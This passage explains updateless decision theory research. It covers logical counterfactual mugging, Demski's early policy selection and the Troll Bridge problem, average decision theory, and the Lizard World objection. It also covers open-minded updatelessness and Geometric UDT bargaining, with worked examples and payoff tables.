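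Slepnev traced the difficulty to the logic itself. In the discussion of *Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018), a post on the foundations of decision theory, he called theories like PA "already updateful" because they can prove that a sentence holds. An updateless agent can compare policies without using what it has seen, but it cannot ignore a theorem in the same way. Once PA proves that D is even, D is even in every model of PA, so there is no model in which a readiness to pay earns $10,000. Slepnev suspected that first-order logic, in which PA is written, might need a replacement, but he had no idea what an updateless logic would look like.

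### Paying for an impossible world

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying anyway. An AI that cannot yet compute D has to write a program P, which will later face Omega with enough computing power to find D. The AI receives whatever P earns. All that matters about P is whether it pays, so writing P amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if D is odd and loses $100 if D is even. An AI willing to bet on digits will write a program that pays. If the AI itself faced Omega and refused, it would be acting differently from the program it would have written. To avoid this, it has to be logically updateless, which means keeping its early probabilities for mathematical sentences forever. It must go on caring about worlds where D is odd even when "D is even" has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

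One commenter on the post did not accept the conclusion and tentatively answered that the agent should not pay. In ordinary UDT, the agent learns from an observation only where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds. When it computes D, it learns something about the collection itself, which changes the value of every policy.

Others doubted that Omega's prediction makes sense. If D is odd, Omega has to determine what the agent would have done after verifying that D is even, but no correct verification could show that. When D is odd, PA proves both "if D is even, the agent pays" and "if D is even, the agent refuses", so one proposal was for Omega to believe whichever has the shorter proof. But the proof of D's parity might be shorter than any proof about the agent, and then the agent could lose the $10,000 whatever its policy. The proposal's defender replied that a digit may serve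 as a coin only if its parity is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent.

If Omega makes its prediction before anyone knows anything about the parity of D, nobody has to imagine false arithmetic. Omega writes down r, its probability that the agent will pay if D is even. Later, everyone computes D. If D is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000 with probability r, and if it is even, the agent chooses whether to hand over $100. An agent that cares about its prospects before the computation still does best with a policy of paying.

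How Omega picked the digit also matters. The result of a fair coin doesn't depend on what Omega wants, but Omega could have chosen a digit it already knew to be even. A commenter who raised this worry was willing to pay if Omega had first tossed a coin to decide whether to ask for money when the digit was even or when it was odd.

### Letting early prices choose

A logical inductor's early prices reflect its uncertainty about D. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017) bases a decision method on this. In round n, the agent has time to run its inductor for n days. It first runs the inductor for only f(n) days, where f(n) is far smaller than n, for example log n. The agent uses the prices from day f(n) to choose a policy, which specifies how to use the prices from day n.

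A policy here is a program that takes all the prices of day n, written Pₙ, and outputs an action. The agent thus treats its own later calculations as an observation. Let Sₙ be the set of programs it considers in round n, let m = f(n), and write E_m for expected values by the prices of day m. The rule is:

```
best_n   := the p in S_n with the highest
            E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p )
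policy_n := a random member of S_n in an exploration round,
            otherwise best_n
A(n)     := policy_n(P_n)
```

The formula uses x instead of n because, after only m days, the market may not yet trade sentences that mention a number as large as n. The market therefore values each policy for an unspecified round x with f(x) = m. If f(n) is log₂ n rounded down, the prices on day 20 determine the policy for every round from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. The policy's output can still depend on sentences about the actual n. Demski also assumes that traders with exponential computing time, instead of the usual polynomial time, cannot exploit the inductor, so that the early prices are good enough to choose a policy.

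In exploration rounds, the agent tries a random policy, so it eventually learns what each policy earns. The early inductor cannot predict these rounds, but anyone who can rerun the inductor's first f(n) days can. This changes the result in Garrabrant's game, where the agent receives up to 100 if a predictor expected it to take 5. A predictor that can see which policy the agent has drawn predicts its choice even in exploration rounds, so the agent learns to take 5 instead of 10.

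The set Sₙ has to grow, or it might never include the best policy, but it must grow slowly. Suppose one policy is worth 8, and a thousand others are worth nothing but each has a 1% chance of an early price of 10. About ten of the worthless policies will look better than the good one, and the rule will pick one of them. The price of any single policy becomes accurate in time, but if policies are added fast enough, most of the set will always be too new to have reliable prices.

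If the set of policies grows slowly, traders correct the error. When the chosen policies earn δ less than their prices on average, a trader can bet against every policy priced within some smaller margin ε of the highest. It can't bet against only the highest-priced policy, because its orders must vary continuously with the prices. The set must grow slowly enough for the trader to do this in the time it has. Demski did not work out the rate but thought it quite likely that a suitable one exists.

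One possible policy is to take the action with the highest expected utility according to the prices of day n, so the early inductor can leave the decision to the later one whenever that looks better.

### What the method decides

The agent takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem because it learns from exploration what both choices earn. In counterfactual mugging, it pays whenever D is too hard for the early inductor to compute. If q is the early price of "D is odd", paying looks better when 10,000q > 100(1 − q), so any q above about 1% is enough. The agent also learns the best policy in Garrabrant's game with the hidden bit, provided that the early inductor has not yet learned the bit.

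In the proof-based versions of Agent Simulates Predictor, one side had more computing power and the other had a stronger theory. With inductors, running longer gives both advantages, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust stronger theories. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* therefore gives the agent n days and the predictor g(n) days, where g(n) is less than n. The predictor fills the closed box if it assigns at least 95% probability to "the agent takes one box".

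An agent that acts directly on the prices of day n can work out whether the closed box is full. It takes both boxes, and the predictor learns to leave the closed one empty. An agent that chooses its policy on day f(n) does better if f(n) is much smaller than g(n). The predictor can then rerun the choice of policy and respond to it, so the early inductor learns to expect a full box when the policy is to take one box. The agent could still calculate what is in the box, but its policy doesn't use the answer.

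The best policy against the 95% cutoff takes one box slightly more than 95% of the time, at random as far as the predictor can tell, and otherwise takes both. This earns about $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead fills the closed box in proportion to its price for one-boxing, each extra percentage point of one-boxing adds $10,000 to the closed box and forfeits $10 from the open one, so the agent takes one box every time.

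Demski next considers an agent whose creator ran it only after checking that it would plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. If f(n) is small enough that the early inductor has not determined whether the agent exists, the agent plants flowers for the same reason that it takes one box. If the inductor starts with axioms about the agent or with the agent's sense data, it can infer from the beginning that the agent exists, and the method fails. The agent also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, because no policy changes the probability of the disaster.

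The Prisoner's Dilemma is still unsettled. A plausible policy, which Demski calls NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its price for "the other player cooperates". Two NicerBots push each other up to full cooperation, but this isn't an equilibrium. If one player adds five percentage points to its price, it always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. With the earlier payoffs, that opponent averages 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 2.05, slightly more than the 2 it would get by always cooperating. Demski thinks play might stay close to NicerBot anyway. He also expects the situation to change a great deal if the two players use different functions f.

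### How early the choice should be

These results depend on choosing f well. A logical inductor can have absurd prices on any early day, and with f(n) = log₂ n the agent uses day 20's prices to choose its policy for about a million rounds.

A slower f makes the agent pay in games about easier digits, but it also makes the agent accept worse bargains. Suppose the early inductor still assigns 10% probability to "2 + 2 = 5". If Omega runs its game on that sentence, the policy of paying $100 looks worth 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100 = $910, so the agent pays and loses $100 in each such round. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, and he complains that his own method, which he calls a dirty trick, gives no guidance on where to stop.

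Paul Christiano asked how the method differs from UDT 2, an informal proposal in which the agent itself decides how long to think before it chooses a policy. Demski answered that UDT 2 had no precise definition, and that his own agent is only mostly updateless, to a degree that f determines. Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the start and deciding at once how to respond, but an inductor's first prices are too inaccurate for it to recognize a mugging.

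Richard Ngo later proposed another level, in which the prices of day f(f(n)) determine how the agent uses the prices of day f(n), which determine how it uses those of day n. Martín Soto replied that the same problem remains, because extra levels protect better against learning the wrong fact too soon but also give more influence to the silliest prices. He thought that no general solution exists. In his view, prices are chaotic because the inductor has not learned enough, while the agent fails to pay because it has learned too much, so one would have to know in advance which facts to learn. Demski preferred to look to human intuitions about which facts an agent should set aside. The agent may hand control to beings that nobody thinks exist if it sets aside too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it sets aside too little.

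### Troll Bridge

Choosing early does not help with Troll Bridge, a problem that Demski credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat. The simplest version uses only PA. An agent can stay where it is, which yields 0, or cross a bridge. Crossing yields 10 unless PA is inconsistent, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

If modal UDT searches PA and tests crossing first, evaluation by rank shows that it crosses only at rank 0. Everything is provable at that rank, so the agent crosses, and the bridge blows up because PA is inconsistent there. Because of this case, PA does not prove that crossing yields 10, so the agent stays at every higher rank. "If the agent crosses, the bridge blows up" is therefore true at every rank, so PA proves it. Yet if PA is consistent, a program that always crosses gets 10.

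The optimality theorem applies here, and an agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 does cross. But if the troll acts on an inconsistency in PA+1 instead, that agent doesn't cross either.

One can defend the proof-based agent, since it has no proof that the bridge is safe and its rule ignores probabilities. An agent that uses probabilities should be able to judge the risk small and cross, but Demski's version of the problem for early policy selection shows why it does not. Staying yields 5 and crossing yields 10, but the troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent crosses because of exploration. Let K be the sentence "if the agent crosses in round n, its utility is 0".

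1. Suppose that a proof of K has appeared by day f(n), and that the agent crosses in round n.
2. It crosses either because the round is an exploration round or because the best policy by the early prices is to cross.
3. Since K has a published proof, the early prices value crossing at about 0 and staying at 5. If n is large enough for the prices to respect such proofs, the best policy is to stay.
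4. So the round is an exploration round, the troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is 0.
5. For large n, then, if a proof of K appears by day f(n), K is true.
6. The agent's theory can prove step 5, so by Löb's theorem it proves K for all large n.
7. Once the early inductor has this proof, the best policy is to stay, and the agent crosses only in exploration rounds.

The agent makes K true by refusing to cross. In ordinary rounds, it would be safe on the bridge. It may have crossed for a very long time, earning 10 in each ordinary round, before it finds the proof and stays put for 5. It would stay even if the explosion left it with 4.999 instead of 0, because it is certain of the explosion and has no risk to weigh against the gain.

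A smaller f only delays this. The argument covers all large n at once, so its proof has essentially a fixed length and appears on some day d. Any f that keeps growing eventually exceeds d. If d is 100 and f(n) is log₂ n, the agent stops crossing near round 2¹⁰⁰. An f that stopped growing could avoid the proof, but the agent would choose all its later policies using the prices from a single early day.

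Demski had not checked the sketch in detail, and Christiano doubted it. Christiano raised the case of a trader that starts with 90% of the money in the market and strongly favors crossing. Demski answered that if prices jump to $1 as soon as a proof appears, this trader loses its money at once and step 3 holds. An ordinary inductor's prices come to reflect proofs quickly but not immediately, and Demski conceded that this difference might block the argument. The usual form of Löb's theorem also does not apply directly to step 6, because a search that stops on day f(n) cannot find every proof in PA.

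### Attempts to cross

One later variant of the inductor exploits the weak point in step 3 by limiting how much each trader may bet, so traders who have seen the proof of K can no longer force the price to follow it. The agent may keep disbelieving the proof, so step 5 fails and the agent crosses. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* grants that this kind of looseness can work but finds it unprincipled. Tightening the link between prices and proofs otherwise improves the inductor by removing easy profits, but here it would make the agent's decisions worse.

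Removing exploration would also make this troll harmless. But exploration serves the same purpose as the chicken rule, and an agent without it can again hold false beliefs about actions it never takes. A learning agent that explores but doesn't reason from proofs can do well if it starts out optimistic. It crosses in ordinary rounds, gets 10, and has no reason to stop. This avoids the problem but doesn't explain what is wrong with the argument.

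The reasoning does seem wrong in a familiar way. A chess player might see a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but conclude that it would fail because only weak players put their queens in danger and a weak player would bungle the next three moves. The player has judged the move by what making it would reveal about them, before working out where it leads.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes separate beliefs about actions to prevent this. Suppose the agent's separate estimates are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, in the version where the explosion yields −10. Assume, as the Löbian argument does, that the agent has a proof of K, the statement that crossing yields −10. The conditional expectation falls, but nothing forces the separate estimate to change. The agent therefore crosses for a good reason and gets 10, so the step from "K has a proof" to "K is true" fails.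 Without that step, no proof of K appears, and the two kinds of expectation never actually differ.

A troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent relies on estimates that differ from its conditional expectations. The post replies that this only punishes agents that don't reason like an EDT agent, and an EDT agent doesn't cross either. No agent could then win, so the agent would have made no mistake. The extra axioms the post seeks must therefore make the estimates agree with the conditional expectations in real situations, without forcing the estimates to follow every proof. The post also suggests a basic kind of conditional bet that a proof of "if B, then A" does not automatically settle, but it has constructed neither the axioms nor the bet.

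### Averaging over a sequence of problems

To get an agent that pays Omega, *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* instead assumes that the problem of untaken actions is solved, so the agent can reliably calculate what it would have earned under another strategy. An agent that knows D is even still sees no gain in paying. But if Omega repeats the game with successive digits of π, always paying earns about $4,950 per round, while always refusing earns nothing.

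Average decision theory acts on such averages. The agent has a finite list of strategies and a small number ε. In each round it does the following:

1. Calculate the average utility that each strategy would have earned over the rounds so far.
2. If some strategy's average is more than ε above that of the strategy now in use, switch to the strategy with the highest average.
3. Otherwise, keep the current strategy.

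The theory has a guarantee for tail-dependent problem sequences, in which early choices don't affect the long-run average utility. More exactly, if two strategies agree from some round on and the average utility of one converges, the average utility of the other converges to the same value.

**If the sequence of problems is tail-dependent and the average utility of every listed strategy converges, the agent's average utility also converges, to a value no more than ε below that of the best strategy on the list.**

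Eventually, every average stays within ε/4 of its limit. From then on, the agent switches strategies only if the new one's limit is at least ε/2 higher than the old one's. There are finitely many strategies, so the agent can switch only finitely many times and eventually keeps one strategy forever. By tail-dependence, its earlier choices do not affect its long-run average. No other strategy's limit can be more than ε higher than that of the strategy it keeps, because the agent would then switch again.

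The small margin ε keeps the agent from switching between strategies that are almost equally good. If the averages are too hard to calculate, the agent can estimate them with a logical inductor, and the guarantee holds no matter how slowly the estimates improve.

The agent pays Omega even though it knows every digit. One commenter compared the averaging to artificial uncertainty about mathematics. In the post's interpretation, the agent acts as if it did not know which problem in the sequence it faced.

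The result therefore depends on the sequence. If the sequence includes only rounds in which the digit is even, paying loses an average of $100 per round and the agent refuses, although the rounds themselves have not changed. The agent pays as long as even digits make up less than about 99% of the sequence. The sequence acts as a prior, and the post does not identify a universal one to use by default. The theory's guarantee also does not cover early decisions whose effects last forever.

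Demski's later method doesn't require placing a problem in a sequence. But its early prices still reflect a policy's value across all the rounds x with f(x) = m, so they also depend on the other rounds.

### A prior that already knows π

A universal inductor is a logical inductor that sees no theorems and whose prices form a proper probability distribution at every stage. Conditioning it on the theorems of PA makes it act as an inductor for PA. It therefore seems to give an agent a prior to return to, which ordinary inductors lack. The agent could choose its policy using the unconditioned distribution and use the theorems only to look up its action.

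But this distribution expresses uncertainty about which theory is true, not about the output of a computation. It ranges over infinite strings of bits and favors those with short descriptions. A short program generates the binary digits of π, while a string that matches π for a million places and then differs takes longer to describe. After observing enough digits of π, the inductor in the limit assigns probability close to 1 to the correct values of much later digits, even if it has been given no information about PA.

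In counterfactual mugging, let q be the agent's probability that D is odd. The policy of paying is worth 10,000q − 100(1 − q), which is close to 10,000 if q is near 1 and close to −100 if q is near 0. So an agent with q near 0 or 1 is willing to pay only when it is nearly sure that Omega will not ask. If Omega rewards this willingness, the agent gets $10,000 for odd digits and loses nothing on even ones. It averages $5,000 over many digits, slightly more than the $4,950 from always paying.

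This describes the inductor in the limit. At any finite time, some digits are too distant for it to compute, and it gives each of these about the same probability of being odd as even. The logical version of the problem was meant to be about such digits.

### Against full logical updatelessness

Whether Omega rewards this willingness depends on how it tests the agent. To find out what the agent would do if an odd digit were even, Omega has to make some of the agent's calculations give the wrong answer. An inductor contains traders that compute π by every efficient method, including disguised and encrypted ones. If Omega changes only the calculations it recognizes, the others still give the true digit.

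Two inductors can both know that D is odd and still earn different amounts. In the first, most of the money belongs to traders whose methods Omega doesn't recognize. That inductor still believes during the test that D is odd, so it is willing to pay and earns the $10,000. In the second, Omega alters most of the traders, so the inductor comes to believe that D is even, refuses to pay, and earns nothing. Because Omega treats the two differently based on how they compute the digit, the problem is unfair in Slepnev's sense, and doing badly on it is weak evidence against a decision theory.

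An agent also has a reason to learn as much as it can before choosing a policy. Suppose X is a fair bit, and a second bit Y equals X with probability 75%. Omega pays $2 if Y is 1 and the agent would have paid $1 had Y been 0. The agent may look at X first.

| What the agent does | If X is 1 | If X is 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always pays, without looking | $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0.50 |
| looks, and pays only if X is 1 | $1.25 | $0 | $0.625 |

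Looking helps here because Omega keeps X the same when it imagines a different Y. If Omega changed X as well, the agent would do better to fix its policy first. The agent should therefore learn every fact the predictor holds fixed and set aside only those it varies. On this view, the agent pays to influence a particular calculation inside the predictor and need not care about worlds where arithmetic is different.

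The argument is weaker when Omega writes down its prediction before anyone can compute D. Omega then has no false calculation to set up, and no inductor can escape through a disguised method, but a policy of paying is still best from the earlier standpoint. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* expresses many reservations about logical updatelessness but calls it the best hope for problems like counterfactual mugging. One reservation is that logical updatelessness may cause serious trouble between several agents.

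In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent wins by choosing its policy early enough for the predictor to respond to it. If two agents both use this method, each gains by choosing before the other, so each has a reason to make its f smaller. But a smaller f makes the agent's early prices less reliable, and choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing an action. An agent can coordinate with its copies because they all start from the same prices, but there is no reason for two separately built agents to have the same early prices. If each commits to demanding $9 of a $10 split before learning anything about the other, both get nothing.

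## Priors that reward refusing to be updateless

An updateless agent always judges its policies by the same prior, so a strange belief in that prior can affect its decisions no matter how much it learns later. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that this casts doubt on UDT's best-known success, paying in counterfactual mugging.

### One coin, week after week

In Demski's first example, Omega asks an agent for $100 because a coin it tossed landed tails. It then asks for another $100 every week, forever, because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in each week for which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

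Each visit is as good a deal as the first when judged by the prior. To keep the totals finite, suppose money loses 0.1% of its value with each week of delay, so that a weekly payment that never ends is worth 1,000 immediate ones. Always paying is worth 1,000 × $4,950 = $4.95 million, never paying is worth nothing, and paying in only some weeks is worth an amount in between. A UDT agent therefore pays forever, even though it has known since the first week that it is on the losing side.

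Omega can also use the same digit of π every week. Demski expects readers to doubt more and more that the agent should keep paying, because it seems to be wasting money on a world that never existed. Several readers had no such doubts. One noted that the game amounts to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and couldn't easily see why later payments would be wrong if the first was right. Demski conceded that the example persuades mainly people who already agree with him, and he came to prefer his second example.

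### Lizard World

People who say that UDT pays Omega usually assume that the agent's probabilities match those in the problem description. A real agent would have to learn that it faces Omega, which requires a broad prior that gives some probability to many different worlds. UDT then pays only if nothing else in the prior outweighs the $4,950.

Demski imagines a Lizard World whose inhabitants value updateful behavior, meaning behavior that fits a theory that updates on what it observes. They reward the agent greatly if its policy agrees with such a theory everywhere except in its response to their own offer. That offer is itself a counterfactual mugging, with Earth as the losing side. Demski gives Lizard World a prior probability of 50%, but a far smaller one is enough if the reward is large. Let ε be that probability and R the reward, and suppose that the agent otherwise lives on Earth and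 meets Omega once:

- pay Omega on Earth: (1 − ε) × $4,950
- refuse Omega on Earth: ε × R

If ε is one in a million and R is $10 billion, paying is worth just under $4,950 and refusing is worth $10,000, so the agent refuses.

Evidence does not change this comparison for the updateless agent. After many years on Earth, an updateful agent might give Lizard World a probability of 10⁻³⁰, making the reward worth almost nothing to it. The updateless agent still multiplies R by its prior probability of one in a million. Its policy can differ between Earth and Lizard World, but the lizards base their reward on what it would do on Earth. Seeing that it is on Earth only tells the agent which part of the policy to carry out. No-mega, the being who rewards people for refusing Omega, raised the same problem, but had to be about half as likely as Omega to matter.

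A prior favoring simple hypotheses might give little weight to lizards who care about Earth in particular, but Demski answers that they could care about many worlds. Suppose they split the $10 billion evenly across a million worlds, giving the agent a share for each world where it refuses, and that Earth has half of the prior. Refusing on Earth is then worth one cent on average, while paying is worth about $2,475, so the agent pays. But the lizards could instead reward only agents who refuse every such deal in all other worlds, so that one payment on Earth would forfeit the whole $10 billion. Refusing everywhere is then worth $10,000 on average, and paying everywhere is worth at most about $4,950 if there is one mugging per world, so the agent again refuses on Earth.

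Another reader suggested that the prior might contain just as many anti-lizards, who penalize whatever the lizards reward. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case but thought it unlikely that everything cancels. The cancellation would have to be very close, because with rewards of $10 billion, the lizards outweigh Omega if their total probability exceeds the anti-lizards' by about one in two million.

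The most serious reply is that updateful agents have the same problem. Someone might believe that a god who never intervenes will reward them after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. On this view, both kinds of agent simply need a reasonable prior. Demski answers that an updateful agent has three protections:

1. Evidence can lower the probability of a heaven or hell.
2. A prior that favors simplicity either starts such hypotheses off with little weight or makes them respond sensibly to evidence.
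3. People can correct the agent's estimates of value directly.

None of these helps an updateless agent much. It still weighs worlds by their original probability after observations have ruled them out, simplicity does not clearly exclude the lizards, and feedback arrives too late to change the prior. Updating does protect an updateful agent from worlds it has ruled out, but it can't rule out a god who never intervenes, because it would observe the same things if there were no god.

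### Requiring the agent to learn

Demski considers two conditions that would limit the influence of such worlds. Let Pₜ be the agent's prior updated on everything it has observed by time t.

**Eventual Learning.** At each time t, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) grows without bound.

The agent stays updateless about recent observations but eventually takes each one into account. Suppose f(t) is t/2 and Omega first reports the result of its coin toss in week 10. The agent pays in weeks 10 to 19, losing $1,000 in total, and refuses from week 20 on. Had the coin landed heads, the same policy would have earned it $100,000. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because its prior never includes the latest toss. It also stops obeying the lizards once its prior includes the evidence that it lives on Earth.

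The condition leaves the choice of f open, as early policy selection did. Setting f(t) = t satisfies it and makes the agent fully updateful. Demski proposes the condition only to show that UDT can refuse to learn, not as a true requirement of rationality.

The second condition, **Learning-UDT**, keeps the original prior and restricts what it may contain. For each n, there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions are also best according to Pₙ. A prior with a permanent Lizard World violates this, and so does one that allows Omega to use a single coin forever. Demski compares the condition to the assumption in learning theory that the world contains no deadly traps. He does not know whether a prior can satisfy the condition and still be rich enough for the agent to learn that it faces a counterfactual mugging.

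In a dialogue at the end of the essay, an imaginary critic rejects both conditions. The critic says that the first makes the agent inconsistent over time, and that under the second the agent is deluded unless something explains why reality should satisfy the condition. The critic adds that UDT departs from the best behavior on Earth only when it has a good reason. Demski concedes that nothing in reality rules out his examples, but he denies that a reason according to the prior is always a good reason. The two look alike in descriptions of decision problems because those descriptions stipulate a prior that fits the situation.

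### Revising the prior without updating

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* uses that name for theories that allow some changes to the prior without fully updating on evidence. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, developed the idea for agents that have not thought of everything. For example, a player who discovers a rule halfway through a board game had never thought of the rule, which is different from being uncertain about it. A prior gives no probability to a possibility the agent has never thought of, so the agent cannot account for it by updating in the usual way.

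A closed-minded agent keeps its plan when it becomes aware of something new. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. Its prior changes when it becomes aware of a new possibility, but not when it learns which possibility is actual. Macé and colleagues also want to let the prior change when the agent discovers better principles for setting priors, though they do not develop this idea.

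One concern is commitment races, in which each agent tries to commit to its demands before its rival does. An agent that commits early has considered very little, and if it is closed-minded, it cannot later correct for what it overlooked.

Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor foresees her policy and swerves if she would dare regardless, so Alice plans always to dare. Then she sees the predictor dare, and she first considers that he may be "crazy", meaning he dares whatever she does. Let p be the prior probability she now thinks she should have given to this.

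- dare anyway: p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 0 = −10p
- swerve if the predictor dares: −1

Open-minded Alice swerves if p is above 1/10. For example, daring is worth −5 when p is one half. If p is below 1/10, she dares and crashes, for the same reason that an updateless agent pays Omega. An updateful agent that has seen the predictor dare will swerve whatever p is, because the predictor has already moved.

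A normal predictor can exploit Alice's willingness to consider new possibilities. He knows that if he dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he dares and she gets −1 instead of 0. Alice could prevent this by ignoring new possibilities when considering them would make her exploitable, but then she would crash into every crazy predictor. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable policy because it is best under the prior that Alice now endorses.

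In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, the person who wrote the original post on commitment races objected that agents would still race, now by behaving in unexpected ways to get new threats into each other's priors. The reply was that others can influence an open-minded agent only by pointing out possibilities it would have wanted to consider from the start. This defends Alice's choice given her new prior, but the normal predictor's trick remains just as profitable.

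Much also depends on how the agent arrives at p. Under reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule, becoming aware of something new should not change the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities. But whether Alice swerves depends on the probability of the new possibility, which the rule does not set. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, also argues that no plausible restriction of the general version of the rule gives the right results. Schipper (2025) proposes an extension in which an agent unsure of its prior may drop it on becoming aware of something new.

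An open-minded agent can still refuse Omega because of Lizard World, since learning that it lives on Earth is not a permitted reason to revise its prior. An agent that has never thought of Lizard World may even start refusing once somebody describes it. Open-mindedness prevents these refusals only if the agent decides, on reflection, that it should have given Lizard World almost no probability.

Demski's essay goes further. Suppose we know exactly what people value, can build a working UDT program, and have only to choose its prior. A very broad prior would sacrifice people's interests to worlds they do not believe in. The natural choice is people's own prior, but nobody can write it down. If we had narrowed it to two candidates, and acting on an even mixture would be catastrophic as judged by the correct one, we would want the program to find out which is correct and use it. Demski thinks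 people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

One reader replied that ordinary UDT can already handle this. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening another loses $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. A UDT agent with enough time does the computation and opens the envelope with $100. Without enough time, it opens neither. Demski's answer led to his next proposal.

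### Bargaining between hypotheses

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski asks whether an updateless AI could learn what people value. The AI gives even odds to two hypotheses, that people value puppies and that they value rainbows, and it will find out which is true as soon as it starts. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and making the wrong thing is worth nothing.

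If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in its own world, the best policy is to find out what people want and make it. But a hypothesis may also assign value to what happens in the other world. Demski calls such hypotheses, which the LessWrong user Diffractor discovered, "nosy neighbors". For example, people in puppy world might care whether there would have been puppies if the AI had found itself in rainbow world. This doesn't require other worlds to exist, since someone in puppy world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow world.

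| Policy | Average value if each hypothesis counts only its own world | Average value if each counts both |
|---|---|---|
| always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| make the thing people do not value | 0 | 95 |
| make the thing people value | 95 | 95 |

In the last column, UDT always makes rainbows. If people in fact value puppies, the AI discovers this at once and makes rainbows anyway.

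Demski proposes to treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they reach no agreement, the agent follows a fallback policy, π_b, which is whatever an updateful theory would do. Following Nash's solution to bargaining problems, the agent chooses the policy π that maximizes the product of the gains over this fallback:

∏ᵢ [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)].

Here Hᵢ is the i-th hypothesis and E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the expected utility of π if Hᵢ is true. In the nosy version, the fallback makes the thing people value, which gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Always making rainbows gives them 0 and 200, so the gains are −90 and 100. Always making puppies gives them 180 and 0, so the gains are 90 and −100. The product of the gains is −9,000 in both cases. The product is 0 for the fallback and for making the thing people do not value, which also gives the hypotheses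 90 and 100. Any policy that benefits one hypothesis harms the other, so no trade would benefit both. The agent can keep the fallback, which averages 95, if it breaks ties in the fallback's favor.

The rule differs from updating only when there are gains from trade between the hypotheses. Suppose puppies are worth 60 if made in puppy world and 90 if made in rainbow world, while rainbows are worth 120 in puppy world and 100 in rainbow world. The agent makes only one thing in each world.

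| Policy | Puppy hypothesis | Rainbow hypothesis | Average | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fallback | 60 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| rainbows in puppy world, puppies in rainbow world | 90 | 120 | 105 | 600 |
| always make rainbows | 0 | 220 | 110 | −7,200 |
| always make puppies | 150 | 0 | 75 | −9,000 |

UDT again makes only rainbows. Geometric UDT makes each thing in the world where it is worth more, which gives both hypotheses a better result than the fallback does. An ordinary UDT agent would choose the same policy if it assigned puppy world a prior probability of 60%. Demski describes this general pattern as replacing the agent's honest prior with a fair one. What he calls complete class theorems imply that a policy is optimal under some prior if no other policy improves one hypothesis's result without worsening another's.

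A bargain of this kind can also limit how often an agent pays Omega. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Demski supposes that Omega will use the same coin five times and that the agent starts with $500. The bargain is between the two sides of the coin, and both would be left with nothing if they failed to agree.

| Payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
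| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas maximizing the average would make it pay all five times. But this result depends on the fallback being zero. Under Geometric UDT, the fallback is to refuse, which leaves $500 on each side. Any payment then makes the tails side worse off, so the agent never pays if heads and tails count as separate hypotheses. If they belong to a single hypothesis, "the coin is fair", only their average matters and the agent always pays. Whether the agent pays in the original problem therefore depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses.

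### Objections to the bargain

A reader of *Geometric UDT* noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number. In the first version of the puppy problem, making the thing people do not value loses 90 under one hypothesis and 100 under the other. The product is 9,000, the highest of the four policies, so the formula, taken literally, selects the worst one. The usual remedy is to consider only policies that do at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis, and the reader agreed that one can easily assume the problem away.

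Demski also offers a weighted version that raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability, so that the result depends less on how one divides the prior. Gains below 1 do not make this version favor improbable hypotheses, a worry the same reader raised, because changing the units of a hypothesis's utility multiplies every policy's score by the same factor.

Directly opposed hypotheses are a harder problem. Suppose hats have positive value under one hypothesis and equal negative value under another. Any gain under one is a loss under the other, so a policy that harms neither must have zero gain under both. The product of gains is then zero for every acceptable policy, including the trade that scored 600 in the last puppy example, and the rule no longer prefers that trade to the fallback. One could leave such pairs out of the product while still forbidding any harm to them. But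 if the prior is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite, any policy that improves on the fallback for one hypothesis harms another. Demski expects this to be common when a prior comes from machine learning. He suggests requiring agreement only from a winning coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes people's real values.

Slepnev questioned the aim. He argued that if people really care about all worlds equally under both hypotheses, it doesn't matter which world the AI is in, and it should produce rainbows because they are easier to make. He thought this policy looks wrong only because people want the AI to follow a good process for finding out what they want, rather than maximize an average of two possible values.

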